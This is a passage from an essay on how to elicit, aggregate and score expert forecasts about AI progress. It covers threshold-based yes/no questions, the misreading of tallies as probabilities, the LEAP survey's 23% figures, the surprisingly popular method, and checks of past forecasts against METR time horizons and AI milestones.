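With only the question about 50%, the host would know that the panel was split nine to eleven and that its average probability was between 22.5% and 72.5%. The two extra questions narrow that range to between 30.5% and 63%, and the midpoints give an estimate of about 47%. The extra questions also show that only five of the 20 experts hold a view near either extreme.

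The individual answers improve too. An expert who thinks the chance is 55% would fall in the group with a midpoint of 70%. Reading that answer as 70% adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, while reading a plain "true" as 100% adds about 0.20.

An interviewer talking to one person can learn more by letting each answer determine the next question. Suppose the expert privately thinks the chance is about 30%. The expert would say no to "at least 50%", yes to "at least 25%" and no to "at least 37.5%", which places the chance between 25% and 37.5%, with a midpoint of about 31%. Three such questions divide the scale into eight equal parts, slightly finer than the seven bins that reduced the accuracy of Friedman and colleagues' forecasters only a little on average. Round numbers such as 35% or 40% would sound less odd than 37.5% and work nearly as well. For an unlikely disaster, the questions should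 use much lower numbers, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

The numbers in the questions may influence the answers, and people inclined to agree may say "yes" too often. It helps to ask half the panel whether the chance is above each number and the other half whether it is below. In a show of hands, some people are likely to check how others answer before raising theirs, so paper slips are better.

The other approach is to keep the statement and change the deadline. Michael and colleagues did this with an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in the field's funding and job opportunities. 30% of the researchers expected one within 10 years, and 62% expected one within 30 years. The 10-year question alone would have made it seem that most researchers expected no winter, and the 30-year question alone that most expected one. Together, the answers suggest that the typical researcher expected a winter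 between 2032 and 2052.

For a single expert, the dates show when the probability crosses his or her threshold. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an expert with a threshold of 50% answers "false" for the end of 2027, "false" for 2030 and "true" for 2040. The expert thinks there is an even chance of the event happening within m years, where m is between 4 and 14. Turning this into a probability for one date requires an assumption about how the chance grows. If it is the same every year, the chance of the event within t years is

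P(t) = 1 − (1/2)^(t/m)

For the end of 2030, t is 4, so P is 18% if m is 14 and 50% if m is 4. The expert's "true" for 2040 therefore narrows the range implied by their "false" for 2030 from anything below 50% to between 18% and 50%. The "false" for 2027 adds nothing in this case. An expert who expects progress to speed up would assign less of the probability to the early years, so their figure for 2030 could be below 18%.

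Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI will have subjective experience. Like the AI Impacts survey, theirs gave some researchers dates and asked for probabilities, and gave others probabilities and asked for dates. The median forecasts from the two groups did not differ significantly. They then fitted a curve to each person's answers. But people who had to name years couldn't answer "never", even though the median researcher put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10%. Someone who puts that chance at 30% can't name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it. True-or-false questions about dates avoid this problem, because such a person can keep answering "false".

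Asking for a probability outright is quicker than asking yes-or-no questions about it. For four statements, asking "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%?" takes four questions and gives an exact number each time. Asking three yes-or-no questions about each statement takes twelve, or eight if the host asks about 50% first and then about either 10% or 90%. The yes-or-no version is still worth using with a live audience, which can vote three times in a minute but can't easily call out percentages, and with experts who refuse to name a number but will say that the chance is better than one in ten.

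## Reading a tally of answers

When six of eight experts answer "true", a headline can fairly report that 75% of the panel expects the event. Many readers will conclude that the event is 75% likely, which is the most common mistake in reading a tally. The 75% is a share of the experts, who were not asked for a probability.

Suppose eight experts each think a statement is 45% likely to come true, and each would answer "true" only above 50%. The tally is zero out of eight. Then an impressive new AI model comes out, and each expert moves to 55%. The tally is now eight out of eight, and a newspaper that polled them both times could report a complete reversal of expert opinion. If another model later moves them all to 95%, a much bigger change, the tally stays at eight.

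A tally can even point the wrong way. In this table, every expert has a threshold of 50%.

| What the eight experts believe | Tally for "true" | Mean panel probability |
|---|---|---|
| All at 45% | 0 of 8 | 45% |
| All at 55% | 8 of 8 | 55% |
| Five at 55%, three at 5% | 5 of 8 | 36% |
| Five at 45%, three at 95% | 3 of 8 | 64% |

Most experts on the third row's panel answered "true" and most on the fourth row's panel answered "false", yet the fourth panel gave the event a far higher probability on average.

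### How much a tally reveals about probabilities

A tally does put limits on the mean panel probability. Call the share of the panel that answers "true" s, and assume for now that everyone has the same answer threshold, t. Everyone who said "true" then holds a probability between t and 100%, and everyone who said "false" holds one between 0 and t. The mean is lowest if the first group are all at t and the second group are all at 0, which makes it ts. It is highest if the first group are all at 100% and the second group are all at t, which makes it s + t(1 − s). So

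ts ≤ mean panel probability ≤ s + t(1 − s)

If six of eight experts answer "true", and each expert does so only when they think the statement is more than 50% likely, the mean of their probabilities is somewhere between 37.5% and 87.5%. That range includes the naive reading of 75%, but it also includes 40%. The mean would be 75% if all eight experts were certain, with six at 100% and two at 0%, but otherwise only by coincidence.

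With a threshold of 50%, the range of possible means is always 50 percentage points wide, regardless of the tally or the number of people who answer. This makes it hard to compare two groups. If 70% of engineers and 40% of economists say "true", the engineers' mean is between 35% and 85% and the economists' is between 20% and 70%. The engineers probably think the event is more likely, but their answers don't prove it. To prove that one group's mean is higher, everyone in that group would have to say "true" and everyone in the other group would have to say "false".

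The range also assumes that everyone understood the statement in the same way and was trying to forecast. As an earlier section explained, experts' thresholds differ because some would rather risk believing hype and others missing a danger. If a reader knows only that the thresholds are between 25% and 75%, the lower limit of the range has to be calculated with 25% and the upper limit with 75%. If six of eight experts answer "true", their mean probability is then between about 19% and 94%. If the thresholds could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the mean could be too.

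Thresholds can also change over time, which matters for polls that repeat a question every year. Suppose eight experts all think a statement is 60% likely. They fear looking foolish, so their threshold for saying "true" is 75%, and they all say "false". A year later, bold predictions about AI are respectable and the threshold is 50%. All eight now say "true", although they still think the statement is 60% likely.

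These limits adapt Manski's argument about people's plans. He wanted to know how many people in a population will do something, given the share who say they will. With a threshold of 50%, the share who will do it is at least half the share who say they will, and at most 50 percentage points more than that half. In 1973, for example, 43% of the young men in an American survey expected to be taking academic courses a year later. Manski's limits were 22% and 72%, and 33% were in fact taking academic courses a year later.

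Manski was partly criticizing demographers who had made much the same mistake as the reader of the headline. Two of them found that 40.5% of women in a 1970 survey intended to have more children, but only 34% had any in the next five years. They suggested that the women had failed to foresee how bad the times would be for having children. By Manski's formula, the gap needed no explanation, because the share who had children could have been anywhere from about 20% to 70% even if the women had judged their chances perfectly.

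Unlike the result for an expert panel, his result is about what people go on to do, so it requires them to know the true odds of their own behaviour. That assumption can fail. In the 1973 survey, 17% of the young men expected to be taking vocational courses, which should have meant that at least 9% would be, but only 5% were. The limits on the mean panel probability don't need the assumption, because they concern only what the experts believe. Treating those beliefs as the real odds does need it, and Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally even close to the true odds.

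The other difference is that each young man made his own choice, so the share taking courses could be anything from 0 to 100%. Experts on an AI panel are all forecasting the same event, so those who said "true" will all be right or all be wrong, and neither outcome can confirm or refute a mean of 60%.

When people each forecast a separate event, researchers can check the mean probability against the share of events that happen. Manski describes a 1994 survey that asked about 1,000 American workers for their chances of various misfortunes in the year ahead, and compares the averages with what a similar sample reported in 1995. The men put their chance of having no health insurance at 15% on average, and 15% had none. They put their chance of a burglary at 16%, but only 5% had suffered one. Both averages described the workers' beliefs equally well, but the burglary average was about three times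 the reported rate. A panel's mean probability for an AI event could be as accurate as the insurance forecast or as inaccurate as the burglary forecast, and the outcome of a single event won't show which.

### The two 23% figures in LEAP's first report

Professional forecasting researchers can also confuse shares with probabilities. The first report on LEAP, published by Murphy and colleagues in November 2025, gave two prominent figures of 23%. It presented one as a probability, though neither was.

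The report said that 23% of experts predicted that AI would "saturate" FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, meaning that it would solve at least 90% of the problems. This figure is a tally of the experts whose middle estimate of the score was 90% or more, and who therefore thought such a score at least 50% likely. Because the same threshold applies to every expert, the tally implies that their mean probability of saturation was between 11.5% and 61.5%, so it could have been well above 23%.

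The other figure came from the question about three scenarios for AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, it is a widely useful assistant but doesn't transform society. LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answers were 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The report presented these averages as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

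Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. Another member, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then distinguished three questions that are easy to mix up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third question. A footnote described a question closer to the second, and the main text reported the answers as if they were to the first.

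The three can have quite different answers. To adapt one of titotal's examples, take a forecaster who thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so 36% is also the answer that gives her the best expected score. A forecaster with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. But a forecaster who gave the same answer and expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened, and 5% if it didn't, would think it 33% likely. Readers therefore can't infer much from an answer of 23% about how fast a forecaster expects AI to progress, unless the forecaster also says how well they expect the panel to judge it.

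The panelists may not have answered the question LEAP asked. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly because it described the scenarios in detail, and it didn't end with a reminder of what they were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, admitted misreading it, and titotal thinks others probably did too. Bouchard separately objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher, and starting the scale there may have pushed the answers upwards.

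The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, defended the question but corrected the report. It mainly argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. They would then be unable to score a forecast of the scenario itself, but could still count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger added that if a panelist, Bob, will say "rapid" whatever happens, it is still useful to learn what he thinks his colleagues will say. titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panelists will choose at random.

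Karger also said that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this criticism didn't affect them much. titotal agreed that a mistake about one question in 18 didn't invalidate the report, but pointed out that this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, so people were likely to quote it. Both points seem fair. The institute's arguments are good reasons for asking about votes, but not for calling the answers probabilities. In the corrected text, the average expert thinks that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

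titotal's suggested remedy was to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then to ask about the panel's votes as a separate question that can be scored. LEAP has since moved some way in this direction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a later survey asked panelists for their timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

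### Small panels and shared sources

The limits so far describe only the people who answered. Readers usually want to know what experts in general think, and a panel of eight is a poor guide to that even if it is a random sample. If six of eight randomly chosen experts say "true", a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would say so is about 41% to 93%. With a threshold of 50%, the mean probability among all experts could then be from about 20% to 96%.

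A bigger sample solves only part of the problem. If 600 of 800 randomly chosen experts say "true", the interval for the share narrows to 72% to 78%. But the mean probability could still be anywhere from about 36% to 89%, because adding experts doesn't make each answer more precise.

For most press panels, even the interval of 41% to 93% is meaningless, because it assumes random selection. The New York Times didn't draw its eight panelists at random from a list of all AI experts, so their answers can't be used to estimate what the field thinks. Printing "six of the eight" is more honest than printing "75% of experts", which sounds like the result of a large survey.

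People who trust majorities may have in mind a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group has the same chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, that this chance is above 50%, and that the members' errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right about 73% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%.

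The theorem also works in reverse. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 27% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 only 2% of the time. Experts may well do worse than chance on a particular kind of AI question, for example if a method nobody expected to work suddenly does. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013), a paper about combining the verdicts of computer programs, calls it a common misconception that majority voting can improve any collection of weak judges.

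Independence is an even less realistic assumption. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 309 people predicted the winners of 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections, with between 63 and 76 predictions per race. The average person was right 61% of the time. If the predictions had been independent, each with a 61% chance of being right, the majority would have been right in about 97% of the races. It was right in 79%, which is much better than the average person, but it was wrong about seven times as often as the theorem would suggest.

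The shortfall arose partly because some races were easy and others misled most people in the same direction. AI experts may have the same problem, since they read many of the same papers, benchmark results and company announcements. If the errors in eight experts' probabilities have a correlation of 0.3, averaging those probabilities reduces error less than averaging three independent experts' would.

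Choosing the right forecasters can matter more than adding more of them. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), a simple majority of everyone who took part correctly predicted 66.4% of the US court's cases. The most accurate way of choosing and combining forecasters got 80.8% right, but that is an upper limit, because nobody could have identified that method in advance.

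Shared knowledge can make a majority less accurate than its average member. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to judge the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. All of them knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that knowledge once for each person. Votes on statements about AI breakthroughs may have the same problem, because every expert knows that famous problems usually stay unsolved for another few years, while only one or two may know what a company's unreleased model can do.

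Whether experts share their evidence also affects how to read an average of probabilities. If eight people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence justifies more than 70%. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, describe a common adjustment that pushes an average p away from 50%:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

An earlier study of forecasts about international events found that setting *a* to about 2.5 worked best for crowds that included experts. That value turns an average of 70% into 89%. But if all eight experts got their 70% from the same paper, the average should stay at 70%.

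### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what percentage of others would say "yes". Most people said "yes", presumably because Philadelphia is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident. But those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said "no" expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" got more votes than the group had predicted, and the method is to choose the answer that exceeds its prediction in this way.

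To see why this can work, suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. Everyone knows these two percentages, but not which situation they are in, so their predictions of the "yes" vote fall between 60% and 90%. If the actual vote is 60%, it is below the average prediction, and the right answer is "no". The majority says "yes" in both situations, so one can infer the right answer only from the size of the majority.

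On an AI panel of 20, suppose that 12 people answer "true" and on average expect 85% of the panel to do so. The other eight answer "false" and expect 70% to answer "true". The average prediction is

(12 × 85% + 8 × 70%) / 20 = 79%

Only 60% actually answered "true", so the surprisingly popular answer is "false".

Across 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a simple majority, and 48% fewer on state capitals alone. But some people already knew the answers to these questions, whereas nobody knows what will have happened by 2030, although a few people may have better evidence than the rest.

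Tests on future events have been less impressive. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, applied the method to the 256 games of an American football season, using predictions from people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* corrected a coding error, reducing the number of correct predictions from 174 to 170, and described this as slightly worse than going with the majority. In one game that the Pittsburgh Steelers won, the method chose the Cleveland Browns even though only 22% of people had picked them, because the group had expected 20%.

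Rutchick and colleagues ran three further tests and used a knowledge quiz to identify experts in the first two. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The last column is for FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

| Events and forecasters | Average person | Majority | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 52.8% | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
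| Football, best quiz scores | 54.9% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| Elections, everyone | 60.8% | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Elections, best quiz scores | 67.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| Elections, self-described experts | 68.2% | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The method beat the majority by one to three percentage points among people with proven knowledge, and did clearly worse among people who merely claimed to be experts on politics. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. At best, the method predicted only three or four more election races correctly out of 110.

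Another drawback, noted in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), is that the method chooses an answer without giving a probability. Martinie and colleagues developed a version that gives one. It asks people for their own probability and for their guess at everyone else's average, and gives more weight to those whose two numbers are further apart. Suppose four experts say 30% and one says 80%, and all five guess that the others' average is 35%. The simple average is 40%, but the weighted one is about 65%, because the fifth expert gets more than two-thirds of the weight. This weighting makes sense if the fifth expert has inside information, but it can badly distort the forecast if he holds an unfounded view and knows that nobody agrees with him. The approach did well on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, which again had known answers.

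*Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) describes how the forecasting company Hypermind adapted a related method for a contest about AI in 2030. Participants gave a range of possible values for a quantity, then predicted the crowd's forecast. In the paper's example, with 59 forecasters, Servan-Schreiber and Balick had to make several approximations to get coherent results, such as ignoring any part of a person's forecast with a probability below 5%.

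On a panel of eight, one person changing their answer moves the tally by 12.5 percentage points, far more than the two-point gap that made the Browns the method's answer. An organizer who collects guesses about the other panelists' answers should therefore print them beside the tally rather than use them to overturn it.

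## Checking the answers against what happened

Once the deadlines have passed and a judge has ruled on every statement, the simplest score for an expert is the hit rate, the share of answers that were right. A hit rate means little without a comparison. Most statements in polls about AI describe a change, and if few of the changes happen by their deadlines, someone who knows nothing about AI can score well by answering "false" to everything.

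Suppose a bold expert and a cautious expert each answer 20 statements, five of which come true. The bold expert answers "true" to eight and is right about four of them, while the cautious expert answers "true" to only one and is right about it.

| | Wrong "trues" | Wrong "falses" | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold expert | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Cautious expert | 0 | 4 | 80% |
| Always "false" | 0 | 5 | 75% |

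The bold expert foresaw four of the five events but has no better hit rate than a person who always says "false" and so foresaw none. Whether foreseeing those events justified four false alarms depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an event is three times as bad as a false alarm, the bold expert's mistakes add up to 7, the cautious expert's to 12, and those of the person who always says "false" to 15. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the totals are 13, 4 and 5. Anyone who publishes a hit rate should therefore also report misses and false alarms separately.

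A fair test compares experts with someone who assumes that things will stay as they are. Such a person would answer "false" every time only when every statement predicts a change. They would answer "true" to a statement such as "Most Americans will still never have ridden in a driverless car", so "always false" is the wrong comparison there.

### How little a short list proves

The New York Times gave its panel four statements. A person who tossed a coin for each would get all four right one time in sixteen. If eight people did so independently, the chance that at least one of them got all four right would be

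1 − (15/16)⁸ ≈ 40%

A perfect score by one panel member would be weak evidence of skill, because if eight people answered by tossing coins, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them got all four statements right. Skilled experts can also fall short of a perfect score. An expert with a 70% chance of being right about each statement would get all four right only 24% of the time.

Lengthening the list gradually makes it easier to tell skill from luck. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 statements right, and among eight such people the chance that at least one does is 38%. With 100 statements, the chance that any of the eight gets at least 70 right is about one in 3,000.

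All these figures hold only if the statements are unrelated, and statements about AI rarely are. An enthusiast who answered "true" to all four of the Times's statements was making something close to a single bet, that AI would matter a great deal by 2030. If it does, every enthusiast on the panel may get a perfect score.

### What a wrong "false" leaves out

An expert who wrongly answers "false" may have thought the event 45% likely or only 5% likely. The second expert was much further off, but both answers count equally as wrong on a true-or-false scorecard. Their Brier scores would be 0.30 and 0.90.

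As with Hinton's 10–20%, a single outcome can't refute a forecast of 20%, but it is still some evidence. If one person said 20% and another said 60%, the second person considered the event three times as likely, so if it happens, readers should shift their trust towards that person accordingly. Several outcomes together can provide stronger evidence. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of five unrelated events and all five happen, either the forecasts were too low or a coincidence with a chance of about one in 3,000 occurred.

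Forecasts that express uncertainty can reveal overconfidence even before the outcome is known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for many of them he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was about the percentage of human contestants that the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it is. Carlini saw similar overconfidence throughout the survey. When a panel splits five to three on a true-or-false question, some of its members must be wrong, but the split doesn't show whether any of them were overconfident.

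### The tournament of 2022

The best-documented test of expert forecasts about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates in an earlier section. It ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Those 38 covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

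Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule.

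Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
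| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four surprises are harder to excuse than one. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. But they were related, because a better language model tends to do better on every test, so the chances of all four must be higher than that.

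The tournament didn't ask for "true" or "false", so we can only infer what its participants would have answered. Suppose the statements had been that AI would do at least this well by these dates. With a threshold of 50%, a typical member of either group would have answered "false" to all four and scored zero. Those answers wouldn't have shown that the experts gave the outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. With a threshold of 20%, the same beliefs would have given the typical expert three correct answers and the typical superforecaster one.

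The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that they understood technology better in general. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. In a true-or-false poll, most of the wrong answers would have been "false" for AI and "true" for climate technology, and a combined hit rate would have hidden both patterns.

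Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so an expert's being right about 2025 gives little extra reason to trust their forecast about extinction. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%, so both groups would presumably have answered "false".

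### Milestones that came early

The AI Impacts surveys give a longer record, which shows how much the date in a question can affect whether a forecast is judged correct. In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. About 740 researchers, most of them new, answered the same questions in summer 2022. The writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, but warned that it is "hard and subjective" to decide when AI first achieved something.

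| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in the Python language | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

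By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel had placed six milestones too early and six too late, so it had no consistent bias. The 2022 panel had placed nine too late and none too early. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Three of the nine, including the poker milestone, had already happened when the researchers answered, so some researchers were wrong about what AI could already do. ChatGPT reached another five about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

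The 2016 panel expected AI to give good answers to questions with no definite answer in 2026, and AI did so in 2022. If asked true-or-false questions about this with a threshold of 50%, a typical member would have said "false" to "by the end of 2020" and been right, "false" to "by the end of 2023" and been wrong, and "true" to "by the end of 2030" and been right, all while holding the same belief. An expert who answers this way gets a statement wrong only if its deadline falls between the date the expert expects and the date the event happens, so the editor who picks the deadline has a lot of influence over who will look foolish.

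In the 2022 answers, the order in which the researchers expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. They expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before anything else on the list, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote. This is a worse problem than predicting dates that are too late, because moving every date earlier can correct for too much caution but not for misjudging which tasks are easier.

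Later events have made the forecasts look even more cautious. The 2016 panel gave 2066 as the year when AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and the 2022 panel gave 2037. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude came in November 2026.

Forecasts about AI may also be less accurate than forecasts about other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, with a simple formula based on how often similar things had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

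### LEAP's forecast for the end of 2026

A more recent forecast shows how easily someone can compare a prediction with the wrong number. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of a set of mainly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. The two can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

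Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour below the other two groups' medians.

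Judging by their medians, most of the experts would probably have said "true" if LEAP had asked whether the record would reach three hours, and "false" if it had asked about four. The first answer would have proved right almost at once, and the second now looks doubtful.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Because this is a 50% horizon and METR measured it on new, harder tasks, it does not show that the LEAP panel was wrong by a factor of eight. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old tasks.

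Converting a 50% horizon into an 80% horizon doesn't work. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 11 times its 80% horizon, but dividing 27 hours by 11 gives about two and a half hours, less than METR had measured for Mythos in May. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) discusses an extrapolation from other benchmarks that puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by September. Naam thinks such extrapolations are badly misleading, because 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work inside the company, which works out to about 12 minutes. Neither figure can settle the LEAP question, because it was about METR's benchmark.

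The result could even depend on how METR analyses its data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking account of people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If that applies to the 80% horizon, the May figure would be about four hours, and the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts would already have been too low before the survey ended. METR (2026) itself accepted a slight change in what it was estimating when it moved to a larger set of tasks that January. The size of a forecast's error is also hard to interpret, because equal proportional increases in the horizon are not equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, on METR's tasks, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

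LEAP's medians will probably prove too low, because a model needs to be only slightly better than Mythos to exceed them. Anyone judging them in January should use the highest 80% horizon METR has published for the task set it was using in the spring.

It is also worth waiting until January to check the answers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Times panelists, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, though the harder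 tasks make it impossible to say which of her two guesses was better. Because she had given a range, she could explain in March exactly what had surprised her, whereas an answer of "true" to "more than 20 hours" would have given her nothing to revise.

### When judges disagree

LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, has an annual review of old predictions. In the review of predictions for 2025, the user jessicata ruled on 11 of them and used seven different verdicts: "correct", "partially correct", "false", "mostly false", "likely false", "false, but close" and "false in the relevant sense". When forecasters state claims without qualification, the judge seems to end up adding the qualifications.

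The "false in the relevant sense" went to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said in 2025 that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". jessicata judged this as of September 2025 and ruled out the number of lines as a relevant measure. A commenter replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code and that Amodei probably meant something like that. The discussion produced at least four readings:

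- 90% of all the lines of code that anyone writes, which a simple script could inflate
- 90% of the lines written at Anthropic, which another commenter's source said was untrue
- 90% of the code that large technology companies adopt into their products
- 90% of economically useful code, which the commenter thought fitted the context, a conversation about jobs

The commenter also doubted that judging by Anthropic alone was generous to Amodei, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies that do routine work. The commenter still agreed that the prediction was probably wrong, but the two of them could agree only because the true share seemed to be well below 90% on most readings. If AI had written 95% of lines and 70% of useful code, they could have agreed on the facts and still given opposite verdicts.

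By contrast, a prediction that AI would score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year could be checked without interpretation. The best score was 37.2%, so the prediction was false.

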